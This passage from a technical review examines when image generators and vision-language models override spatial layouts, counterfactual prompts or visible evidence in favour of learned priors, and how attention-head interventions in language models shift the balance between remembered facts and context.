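A more direct test is to keep the prompt fixed and move the boxes. If the generator tends to put an object in a particular place, the object should move less than its box does.

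In *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?*, Han and Zhang (2026) tested whether objects move when their assigned regions do. They used Qwen-Image, an open generator from 2025, with an adapter that ties each phrase in the prompt to a region. Their 96 simple scenes each had two objects, such as a white car and a yellow one. When they shifted one region sideways by 8% of the picture's width, the object moved 91% as far on average. They counted three scenes as zero because they could not match the objects, which accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100%. When they swapped the two regions, the cars changed places, and the average overlap with the assigned regions fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

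Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) got a similar result for lettering in *Planning and Rendering in Concert*. Their system, DuetGen, plans a box for each piece of text in a picture and then draws it. They moved the planned boxes by about a third of their diagonal on average and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The overlap between boxes and lettering fell from 0.918 to 0.904. But a slogan can go almost anywhere on a poster, so the prior in this test was probably weak.

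DuetGen also shows that a layout can fail for reasons unrelated to a preferred position. Chen and colleagues trained one version without an extra signal that made the planner's internal values track the coordinates. A simple readout of those values missed the planned box edges by about 147 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide, and the overlap was 0.35. With the signal, the error was 5 pixels and the overlap 0.92. Without it, the position was already imprecise before it reached the part of the system that generates the image.

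Larger moves of ordinary objects are harder. In *Think, Plan, Paint*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took layouts that a model had already drawn correctly and moved one box so that it touched its old position without overlapping it. The model had to draw the object in the new box and leave the old one empty. PlanGen, an earlier model, placed the object correctly (with an IoU above 0.5) 79.7% of the time, and their own ATLAS-7B did so 90.2% of the time. They attribute PlanGen's misses to "positional inertia", a tendency to leave objects in their first or usual place.

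This would be an override, but the hit rates alone don't establish it. Liu and colleagues do not report where the missed objects ended up. They also started from successes, and a model that succeeds once will sometimes fail on a second attempt even if the box hasn't moved. Detecting inertia would require knowing how often the misses overlap the old box, and how often the model misses when the box stays put.

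*Level-of-Token Diffusion* (2026) includes an experiment that could help test whether learned priors cause placement errors. It generates a subject from a photograph's caption three times with the same starting noise, first with the subject's box in its original place, then with the box moved, and then without any layout. If objects that miss a moved box drift towards their position in the image without a layout, the prior is the likely cause. The paper did not sort the misses this way because the experiment was meant to show that the layout changes the placement, which it does.

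### Where the layout signal gets lost

*TOGBench* examines the internals of an image generator to find the points where a layout loses its influence. It uses aerial scenes, in which vehicles, ships and people are often only 8 to 16 pixels across. The generator, FLUX.1-dev, is a 2024 model fitted with a condition-token adapter. It generated 500 scenes from the layouts of real aerial photographs, with 4,459 objects in total.

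The training loss is the first of three things that weaken the layout's influence. It weights every image location equally, and the boxes cover only about 1.5% of locations, so getting them right lowers the loss very little. The boxed regions are also harder to predict than the background at every noise level.

The second is attention. There were 2,500 image tokens and 2,500 condition tokens, but image tokens gave 72% of their attention to other image tokens, 21% to the text and 6.6% to the layout. The layout's share dropped to 4.7% in the later blocks of the network.

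The third is resolution. Each condition token covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, and 77% of the objects are smaller than that. The token for such an object describes a mixture of the object and the surrounding background.

The benchmark's remedy for the loss is to multiply the error inside boxes by a weight W. If boxes cover a fraction f of the picture, their share of the total weight becomes

share = W·f / (W·f + 1 − f)

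Setting the weight W to 3 raises the share from about 1.5% to about 4% and requires retraining the adapter. A weight of 10 would raise the share to about 13%, but it did no better.

The attention fix requires no training. Before the model converts its attention scores into weights, the method adds log g to the score of every condition token, which multiplies that token's unnormalised weight by g. When the method is applied to the unmodified model, g is 1.5, and the layout's share of attention rises from 6.6% to 9.3%, mostly by reducing attention among the image tokens. Tokens that contain an object smaller than 16 pixels get a further boost of 1.2.

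TOGBench uses three detectors to compare generated objects with real ones on presence, position, class and size. It combines the shortfalls into a detectability score, where 100 means the generated objects are as detectable as real ones. In the two middle columns below, 0 means no worse than real pictures.

| Method | Shortfall in objects present | Shortfall in correct class | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
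| Prompt only, no layout | 0.97 | 0.67 | 7.6 |
| Layout, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.33 | 72.2 |
| Twice the resolution | 0.32 | 0.30 | 75.4 |
| Attention gain | 0.30 | 0.17 | 80.1 |
| Weighted loss | 0.19 | 0.09 | 81.1 |
| Both changes | 0.15 | 0.08 | 85.3 |

The changes did not work by scattering extra objects, since detections outside any box fell from 10.1 per picture to 5.8, close to the 4.7 in real photographs. Bridges improved most, from 36 to 75, while ships got slightly worse. Simply turning up classifier-free guidance, a setting meant to make the generator follow its inputs more closely, lowered detectability to 70.7.

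These results partly test whether tiny objects fail for lack of resolution. Doubling the image size, which gives most objects their own token, raised detectability by 3 points and took almost five times as long. The attention gain raised it by 8 points at the original size with the same weights. The model therefore already had the information and ability to draw many of the missing objects, but it gave the layout too little influence. The test may understate how much resolution matters, because the adapter was trained on smaller images and may work less well on large ones. Even with both changes, detectability stays well below 100, and the smallest objects still lack detail.

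The recovered objects seem to be cases of override, because the model could have drawn them and their absence matched its unconstrained output. Without a layout, the generator puts almost nothing where the boxes are. Omissions alone are poor evidence of override, but the attention gain separates objects the model could draw but left out from those it could not draw. The cause is still unknown for the objects that stayed missing.

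TOGBench tested only one generator, but DuetGen uses similar versions of both remedies and benefited from both. Chen and colleagues raised the loss inside text boxes by 20%, which increased the share of lettering that a text reader could read correctly from 48% to 70%. They also boosted attention from each region of the picture to the tokens describing it. Without this boost, the share fell to 62%. Larger increases did not work better in either case, and the attention boost worked best in the middle layers and the middle of the denoising process.

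### Rewarding agreement with the map

A weighted loss still only asks for a better prediction of noise. ControlNet++, which Li, Yang and colleagues published in 2024, penalises disagreement with the map directly. It takes the generated picture, extracts a new map from it with an existing model (a depth estimator, for instance) and compares that map with the one the user supplied. The difference becomes an additional training loss:

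total loss = noise-prediction loss + λ · difference(supplied map, map extracted from the picture)

The number λ sets how much the agreement counts. Training on a finished picture would take a lot of memory, because the computer would have to keep the intermediate values of every denoising step. ControlNet++ avoids this by adding a little noise to a real training picture that matches its map and having the model remove the noise in a single step. With so little noise, one step gives a picture clear enough to extract a map from.

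The gains over ControlNet were large. For maps that label each region of a scene, the average overlap between requested and generated regions rose from 32.6% to 43.6%. The error in depth fell from 35.9 to 28.3, and a similarity score for line drawings rose from 0.705 to 0.840. The network architecture was the same, so the original ControlNet's failures came at least partly from its training objective. A developer can also make the same comparison after generation and regenerate pictures that fail, but this does not change the model.

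ATLAS applies a related idea to boxes. After ordinary training, Liu and colleagues had the model generate images in groups of 16 for the same layout and used reinforcement learning to favour those that scored better. One of the score's five parts measures how well the detected objects match the boxes. They tested the effect of this stage on prompts without user-supplied boxes. The score for spatial relations hardly changed (from 85.8 to 86.0), while counting improved from 80.8 to 83.4. How much this stage contributed to the hit rates for moved boxes is unknown.

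### When the map overrides the text

A generator can also follow a spatial instruction too closely. ControlNet often reproduces the contents of a depth or edge map at the expense of the prompt. Suppose a user wants a cat playing a guitar and can find only a depth map of a person playing one. The pose is useful, but the map also contains a human head, shoulders and hands, so the result may be a person or a cat with human body parts.

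ControlNet's training probably contributes to this. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala replaced half of the prompts with empty text so that the branch would learn to recognise what a map depicts without a description. This helps users who supply only a sketch, but it also means that a person-shaped outline strongly suggests a person, regardless of the prompt. The map overrides the text here partly because of a learned association between shapes and things, so a prior may contribute to this failure too.

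Turning down the whole branch would loosen the head and shoulders, but also the pose and the guitar. SemanticControl (Joung, Chae and Kim, 2025) turns it down only where the map and prompt disagree. It first runs the generator with a substitute prompt that fits the map, such as "a human playing guitar". The attention in that run shows which parts of the picture belong to the human and which to the guitar. In a second run, with the cat prompt, the method uses this information to weaken the map and strengthen the text where the two conflict. It needs no training and works with depth maps, edges and human skeletons, but the user has to supply a suitable substitute prompt and wait for the additional run. The method is meant for maps that fit the request loosely. If the user wants every contour kept, weakening the map violates that constraint.

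Han and Zhang measured how regions and text compete in a newer system, again Qwen-Image with its region adapter. They wrote 288 requests for two objects in a given order, such as a white toy car above a yellow one. Half of the prompts had an added sentence asking for a gap of at least 5% of the picture's height or width. They ran the same pair of prompts with no regions, with two regions 20% apart, and with two regions 1.25% apart.

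| Spatial input | Success without the sentence | With the sentence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 of 288 | 233 | 37.2 |
| Regions far apart | 276 | 277 or 278 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Regions close together | 46 | 66 | 6.9 |

All pictures had to meet the 5% requirement to count as a success, whether or not the prompt stated it. When the regions were far apart, adding the sentence that stated the requirement could improve almost nothing. When they were close together, there was much more room for improvement, because 230 of the 288 pictures had the right objects in the right order and failed only on the gap. The sentence still helped little, although it had worked well on the same requests without regions.

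A region marks where the adapter applies a description, and the object doesn't have to fill it. The generator could therefore have followed both instructions by ending each car a little short of its region's inner edge. Instead, the cars mostly filled their regions. The average gap grew by 1.8% of the picture's height or width, compared with 6.4% when there were no regions.

Moving the regions together also changed their distance from the edge of the picture, which may have had its own effect. A single AI model made most of the measurements. Han and Zhang tested only one generator and one adapter, and other systems may balance the two inputs differently. With this pair, a user who wants space between two objects is better off moving the regions apart than describing the gap. Setting the regions far apart without the sentence worked 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the sentence without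 the regions.

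## Unusual scenes, drawn from text or read from a picture

Most people give an image generator a sentence, without a layout or depth map. The sentence can still conflict with what the generator has learned by asking for something that photographs almost never show. In 2022 the standard example was a horse riding an astronaut. Generators that easily drew an astronaut on a horse tended to fail when the prompt reversed the two, and critics took this as a sign that the generators were reproducing familiar scenes rather than composing new ones.

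### Reversed relations

Both prompts use the same words, so missing vocabulary can't explain why a generator fails only on the reversed one. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) checked whether the training data explain the difference. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 because its training set is public. With a parser, they searched about 1.4 billion captions for combinations of a subject, a verb and an object, such as dog, chase and ball, and found such combinations in about a tenth of the captions. They then wrote 769 prompts for scenes that someone could in principle draw, covering both orders ("a dog chasing a ball" and "a ball chasing a dog"). The model made one picture per prompt, and five people rated how well it matched the prompt, from 0 to 1.

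A regression estimated how the rating depends on how common the requested relation and its reversal are in the captions, holding constant how often each word appears in other relations. The table shows how much the rating changes when a relation becomes ten times as common.

| Prompts | Requested relation ten times as common | Reversal ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal absent from the captions | +0.31 | |
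| Requested relation absent | | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Both present, requested order more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both present, requested order rarer | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |

Pictures of common relations score higher. When the reversal was absent and the relation had more than 100 examples, 18 of 26 pictures scored above 0.75, the study's threshold for success.

The evidence that a common relation makes its reverse harder to generate is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The effect is large only when the prompt asks for the more common order. When the prompt asks for the rarer order, as in the examples that inspired the study, the effect may be due to chance. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they found no strong evidence that a horse riding an astronaut comes out badly because an astronaut riding a horse is common. They suggest that lower ratings for the rarer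 orders may have weakened the effect. But those ratings averaged 0.46, compared with 0.50 for the more common orders, so they could still have fallen much further.

The roles that things usually play explain some of the failures better. When a relation was absent from the captions, its picture was rated 0.19 lower for each tenfold increase in how often the subject appeared elsewhere as an object. Balls usually have things done to them, so the model may struggle to draw a ball chasing anything. That would still be a prior, but about the usual role of balls rather than about dogs chasing them.

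Some failures look more like inability than override. The researchers picked out six failed pictures from the rarest relations, and five showed only one of the two things in the prompt. Ratings of such scenes can also be unreliable, because a still photograph of a ball chasing a dog looks much like one of a dog running ahead of a ball. The counts are rough too. In a sample of 100 captions where the parser had found a relation, it had done so wrongly in 36 of them.

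Newer open models did no better on reversals. For *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 types of failure and had people judge the pictures. Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 did best of the five models on prompts that reverse a normal relation, but succeeded only 6.67% of the time, and two of the others never did. Four of the five matched colours to objects correctly more than 90% of the time. These success rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke failures. All five models also scored zero on prompts that asked for a certain number of objects, so a very low score isn't by itself evidence that a prior caused the failure.

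### Worlds with different laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a larger test that compares ordinary and altered versions of the same scene. The title refers to a turkey that learns to expect food whenever the farmer arrives, an expectation that fails at Thanksgiving. The benchmark, CF-World, has 1,092 scenarios from physics, chemistry, biology, geography and sociology, each with three prompts. For gravity, the factual prompt might ask for an apple falling from a tree. The explicit prompt would say that gravity pulls upwards and that the apple rises into the sky. The implicit prompt would give only the altered law, so the model would have to infer where the apple goes.

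Gemini 3 Pro drafted the scenarios from laws that pupils learn in middle school. Five of the researchers reviewed 3,000 drafts and kept about a third. An AI judge scores each picture from 0 to 1 by answering a set of questions, with the most weight on whether the main subject follows the stated rule. A model that scores below 0.5 on the factual version of a scenario gets zero on the other two versions.

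Lei and colleagues tested 14 models with two judges. Each cell below gives the score from Qwen3-VL-235B and then the score from Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.11 |
| BAGEL | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| BAGEL with reasoning | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
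| FLUX.2-dev | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |

Every model did worse when the laws changed, and even worse when it had to work out the consequence. Performance fell much less for the closed models, in the last three rows, than for the open ones.

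Lei and colleagues observe that models with better factual scores are not proportionally better at altered scenes, citing Qwen-Image as an example. They suggest that strong priors lock a model into the ordinary version. The observation is fair, but the scores don't support the explanation very well. The Qwen judge is the only one that places Qwen-Image above FLUX.2-dev on factual scenes and below it on explicit ones. According to the Gemini judge, the ten open models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds of scene, and the closed models lead on both. Models that are better at ordinary scenes are generally better at altered ones too. The scoring rule may exaggerate this pattern, because a model that fails a factual scene also loses its points for the altered versions. But the paper's index of resistance to priors divides the explicit score by the square root of the factual score, so a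 good factual score automatically lowers the index.

When BAGEL wrote out its reasoning before drawing, its explicit score rose by 0.13 to 0.15 and its implicit score by 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the judge. Its factual score also rose by 0.08 or 0.09, so part of the gain isn't specific to altered laws.

A model can reason correctly and still draw the wrong thing. In an example from *UReason* (2026), a model had to show a cup of iced coffee after the customer had finished the drink. It worked out the result and wrote a new prompt in which the cup was "empty except for the ice", but then drew brown liquid in the cup. The model may have defaulted to how such a cup usually looks, but its reasoning had also mentioned brown iced coffee, which could have influenced the picture directly.

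Lei and colleagues ran three smaller tests to find out why models fail on CF-World. In one, they replaced the names of objects and attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, so that familiar words would not trigger the images usually associated with them. All ten open models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. In another, they asked for pairs of things that rarely appear together, and scores fell from 0.92–0.99 for common pairs to 0.80–0.90 for rare ones.

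In the remaining test, models applied rules to simple symbols. Most scored poorly even with real rules. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 with both real and altered rules, and the best model reached only 0.61 with real ones. A model that can't apply an ordinary rule will also fail with an altered one, so no prior is needed to explain that failure. The researchers conclude that the failures come mainly from difficulty reasoning about rules, not from associations with particular words. That seems right for the implicit prompts but is less convincing for the explicit ones, which state the outcome. The scores for the explicit prompts also don't distinguish a picture of the ordinary outcome from one that is wrong in some other way.

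### Full glasses and clocks

In another well-known failure, generators asked for a glass of wine filled to the brim tended to draw it about half full, as photographers usually show it. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) includes failures by closed models on similar requests, such as a cup filled to the brim with hot coffee. Many of the obvious mistakes have since become rarer. In *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, Vargas (2026) tried three newer generators in July 2026, including ChatGPT Images 2.0, and found the remaining flaws harder to spot. Nobody seems to have published a careful count for wine glasses on the newest models, but clocks are a close substitute.

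Advertisements almost always show watches set to 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. This result measures the prior directly, which many studies of override do not do. Other prompts asked for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The table covers the 20 models that were current in October 2026.

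| How the prompt gave the times | Pictures with all three clocks right |
|---|---|
| In digits | 34% |
| As a description of where the hands point | 30% |
| The same description, with a drawn dial for reference | 75% |

A picture counted as correct only if all three clocks were right, which is a strict standard. If each clock succeeded or failed independently, the 34% success rate would mean that about 70% of individual clocks were right. Still, about two-thirds of the pictures had at least one wrong clock, which is a high failure rate for such a simple request.

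Describing where the hands should point didn't help, even though the models no longer had to convert a time into positions, so trouble telling the time is probably not the main cause. Given the reference dial, current models can usually draw the requested times, and pictures in which every clock showed 10:10 nearly disappeared. However, a drawing conveys positions more directly than words do, so the improvement could come from clearer instructions as well as from a weaker pull towards 10:10.

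### When the picture is the evidence

The same tendencies in image generators also hinder researchers who study how models read pictures. When Vo and colleagues needed photographs of an Audi with five rings on its badge, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

They needed the pictures to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. A generator that draws four legs when the prompt asks for five has failed to follow an instruction, while a vision-language model that answers "four" about a picture of a five-legged dog has misreported what is there. Both outputs follow a learned regularity instead of the input, so matched items and prior-consistent errors can reveal an override in either kind of model.

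The five models' averages on the altered pictures, 17.05% correct and 75.70% usual answers, conceal large differences between subjects.

| Altered subject | Correct | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
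| One odd cell in a patterned grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The grids differ from the rest because the researchers invented them, so the models had no memory of them to rely on. For the grids, the "usual answer" is the number that would fit the pattern of the neighbouring cells. More than half of the errors matched that number, so a pattern within the picture can also mislead models.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture shows an animal with four legs. Accuracy fell from 100% on the originals to 25.11% on the altered pictures, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This result is weaker than it looks because the right answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures, so a model that said "yes" to everything would score 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. *CounterCount* leaves out such questions because vision-language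 models tend to say "yes".

Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their average accuracy by less than two points, and asking them to double-check raised it by less than three. GPT-5, which came out later, averaged 30.72%. It got 84.72% of the chess-piece questions right but only 4.76% of the animal questions.

CounterCount, which appeared in May 2026 and now includes newer models, is a cleaner test. Its 554 pairs of pictures cover 379 subjects, and each altered picture changes the number of one feature, such as a rabbit's ears. Most of the numbers are small, so counting should be easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose from four possible numbers, with extended reasoning turned off. They averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. On the altered pictures, 77% of their errors were the usual number, compared with about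 33% if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. The models did about as well when they had no options to choose from.

Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model, got 64.6% of the altered ones right. A benchmark of ordinary pictures would therefore rank these two in the wrong order for anyone who needs a model to notice anomalies. Models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with something removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with something added.

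The two studies found conflicting effects of model size. In both model families that Vo and colleagues compared, the larger of two models gave the usual answer more often. In CounterCount, larger models generally gave it less often, except for Gemma-3. CounterCount covers more families and newer models, so its result probably applies better to current models.

### Do the models see well enough to count?

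A model that sees too poorly to count would give much the same answers. Nearly all dogs have four legs, so "four" is its best guess when it can't make out the legs. The errors cluster on the usual number, which rules out random miscounting but not sensible guessing from a poor view. Perfect scores on the original pictures don't rule out such guessing either, since a model could get those from memory.

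The pictures are clear enough for people to count correctly. In CounterCount, people who saw each picture for a few seconds reached 97.5% accuracy on the altered ones. In the study by Vo and colleagues, people counted the legs of altered animals correctly 93.75% of the time after a two-second look. When they had only a fifth of a second, their accuracy was 50%, and about a third of their answers were the animal's usual number, so people also guess from memory when they can't see properly. Raising the resolution by tripling the pictures' width increased the models' accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%.

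If a model recognises a dog and then recalls how many legs dogs have, making the dog harder to recognise should improve the count. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, and average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, though pictures without backgrounds may also be easier to count in because they are simpler. CounterCount kept the counted parts sharp and blurred the rest, which added only 4.3 points, but a sharp leg or feather can still reveal what the animal is. Replacing the animal's name in the question with a general word made almost no difference, so the models evidently recognise the animal from the picture.

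Vo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to check whether the extra leg could be detected from the vision encoder's output in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The probe correctly distinguished four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95.26% of the time. The complete model scored 49.71%, and answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

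This is good evidence, but it has two weaknesses. An image editor had added the fifth legs, so the probe may have learned to detect traces of the editing. The complete model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where no memory of animals could interfere, so it seems to count badly in general, as well as favouring the usual answer.

One of the study's less prominent results supports the rival explanation more directly. The researchers showed o4-mini one normal and one altered animal with the correct counts, and added a hint that the animal it was being asked about had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. The model had mostly stopped giving the usual number, but it still usually miscounted the legs. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to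 60.81%, although some of that could be guessing, since a model told that the number is unusual can try "five".

For o4-mini, then, the prior masked a second problem. The CounterCount results also suggest weak counting, since accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Override better explains errors on small numbers, but it can't account for all of them.

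### Examples that help models use what they see

Examples in the prompt offer another way to separate the two explanations. They don't change the model's weights, and a few are unlikely to teach a model to see, so if they correct an error, the model probably already had the necessary ability.

In October 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* on five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a road sign's shape, saying which way an object faces, and locating one object relative to another. The main test had 650 ordinary pictures and 510 unusual ones, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. Before each question, the models saw up to 32 other pictures with correct answers. The researchers balanced the answers among these examples, and mixed ordinary and unusual pictures where they could, so that a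 model couldn't do better by copying the most frequent answer.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Qwen3-VL saw 16 examples instead of none.

| Model size and task | Unusual pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all tasks | +15.1 | −1.6 |
| 235 billion parameters, all tasks | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, counting | +32.6 | −7.0 |
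| 235 billion parameters, counting | +29.4 | −6.3 |

If the examples had mainly taught the models the answer format, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of picture. Wang and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the examples weakened the prior. But accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its ceiling, so it couldn't have improved much. The drop on ordinary counting questions suggests that the examples also made the models more likely to answer as if a picture were unusual. This is a drawback if most of the pictures a system will process are ordinary.

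A second experiment supports the researchers' interpretation without relying on examples. They identified the parts of each image that the model internally associated with the usual answer, such as those it read as "peacock", and hid them while the model answered. For Gemma-4-31B, accuracy on the counting task rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding the same number of other parts, chosen at random, helped less. The model answered better with less of the picture, which fits the results from removing backgrounds and blurring and makes poor vision a less likely explanation for these errors.

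The examples worked well only in large models. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gains were small and less specific to unusual pictures, and the 8-billion model got worse at judging which way unusually oriented objects faced. Small models also did about as well when the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so they can't have been learning much from them. Among five model families at roughly 30 billion parameters, overall gains ranged from 9.7 points for Qwen3-VL to 30.3 for Qwen3.5.

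For the examples to help, the model also had to be able to count. They helped less with four or five legs than with smaller numbers. When the task was to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, which no prior about animals could affect, the gains were erratic, and for some numbers the examples reduced accuracy.

These conditions may explain why examples helped o4-mini so little. Vo and colleagues gave it only two, and it sometimes treated their labels as possibly wrong. Without the added hint, its accuracy reached just 1.84%, while GPT-4.1 improved from 9.52% to 25.27%. A longer and more varied set might have worked better, but not if o4-mini couldn't count the legs. More examples also take a lot of computation, because the model has to process a dozen or more extra pictures for each question.

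## How the conflict is settled inside a model

A model may break a constraint because the constraint never reached the part of the model that determines the answer, or because it did but the prior had a stronger influence. The outputs can look identical in both cases. A clearer prompt may fix the first failure, but fixing the second requires changing how strongly the constraint influences the answer relative to the prior.

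Researchers use linear probes and interventions to study how a model settles the conflict. A probe can show that information is present in a model's internal values, but not that the model uses it. An intervention changes those values to test whether the answer changes too. Interventions are easiest to interpret when they add no information about the answer. If merely turning off part of the network makes a model switch to the answer in the text, that answer must already have been available inside the model.

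### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the attention heads that settle conflicts between a remembered fact and a false statement. In a typical prompt, the model was told that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital of France. They used only questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, and did most of the detailed analysis on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, models from 2019 and 2021.

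The researchers first turned off attention and feed-forward blocks, a few layers at a time. Attention in the middle and later layers was crucial at the last token position, where the answer begins. They then stopped this position from attending to particular parts of the prompt. Information about the question reached it first. In later layers, "Rome" and "France", both in the false statement, had opposite effects. When the model was about to answer "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking attention to "France" made it less probable. The country's name seems to trigger recall of the learned answer, while the city's name supplies the rival one.

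When the researchers also added a true statement next to the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the correct capital 97.6% of the time, but it seemed to copy the answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. An answer that matches a model's memory may therefore come from the prompt. Swapped passages that still contain clues to the original answer have the same problem.

Jin and colleagues ran the prompt twice, once as written and once with an unknown symbol in place of "Rome". They then repeated the original run for each head, replacing that head's output with its output from the altered run and holding all the other heads at their original outputs. They measured the head's contribution by how much this changed the gap between "Rome" and "Paris". Heads that favoured the remembered answer are called memory heads, and those that favoured the answer in the text are called context heads. The important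 ones were mostly in the middle and later layers.

The researchers removed heads in eight models with up to 13 billion parameters by setting the heads' output to zero. On questions about capitals, removing heads that worked against memory raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the context raised the share of context-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

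Removing heads adds no information, so the stated capital must have been available in most of the cases where the models had not used it. This is good evidence that they had registered the text and still followed the prior. However, registering the constraint was easy in this task. The text named only one city, so a model could find and repeat it without interpreting much of the sentence.

The heads identified using questions about capitals also affected other kinds of facts, but unevenly. On questions about continents, removing them raised LLaMA2-7B's use of memory from 30.9% to 90.5%, but GPT-2 XL's only from 41.5% to 53.1%. Jin and colleagues warn that these heads may have other functions, and they did not test how removing them affects a model's general abilities.

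### Heads that change sides

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, which also reported the low Memo Trap scores for small models, found that heads do not divide neatly into these two kinds. It compared single false sentences with longer passages that argued for the same false answer, and the same head could favour memory in one case and the text in the other.

Li and colleagues identified the four attention heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most raised the probability of a false capital given in a single sentence. With the longer passages, removing two of the four lowered that probability, by 0.17 and 0.13, and made the true capital more probable. They call this superposition, meaning that the same head carries both remembered and contextual information, and its effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

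Superposition undermines head removal in two ways. A list of heads made with one kind of prompt may be wrong for another, and changing one head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently. With the longer passages, Gemma-2b gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and on the top three to 0.24, but on the top ten only to 0.14.

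Their own method, JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), tries to avoid both problems:

1. It scales each head's output up or down on four example questions, and keeps only heads whose effect is in the desired direction, or at least not harmful, for every type of conflict. About five heads with the largest total effects remain in each group.
2. It runs the model once on the new prompt without changing anything, and saves the outputs of the chosen heads.
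3. It runs the model again on the same prompt, adding a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head. The scale can be negative, which subtracts the head's original contribution.

The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so they record what each head did before any intervention changed its input. The table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact. "One run" uses the same approach but changes the heads directly, without saving outputs from a first run.

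| Model and intervention | No false text | One false sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b, none | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2b, heads removed as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Gemma-2b, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| Gemma-2b, two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama2-7B, none | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama2-7B, heads removed as in Jin and colleagues | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
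| Llama2-7B, one run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| Llama2-7B, two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With two runs, both models were almost as accurate as they were without any false text. Removing heads worked just as well for Llama2-7B with single sentences, but much less well with passages. It also made Gemma-2b fail to recall facts that the prompt did not contradict.

These results concern models that give up correct memories. The method can also make models follow the prompt over memory, which is what matters for overrides. On Memo Trap's proverbs, accuracy rose from about 26% to about 76% for Gemma-2b, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Memo Trap's instruction makes no factual claim that the models could distrust. The added values came from each model's own first run on the same prompt, which suggests that the required ending was already available. Results were weaker for passages with swapped names,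 where Llama3-8B improved only from 18.5% to 35.3%.

Li and colleagues also show why training might produce such mixed heads. They analyse a toy transformer with two layers and one head in each. It has to recall facts about a subject, and also copy whichever word followed an earlier appearance of a trigger word. One second-layer head can learn both tasks. When a prompt calls for both at once, the model answers from the text if

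exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄

and from memory if the inequality is reversed. C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word to be copied and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied word and the remembered fact. There is no separate switch in this model, only two products to compare, and training that strengthens the memory raises the right-hand side.

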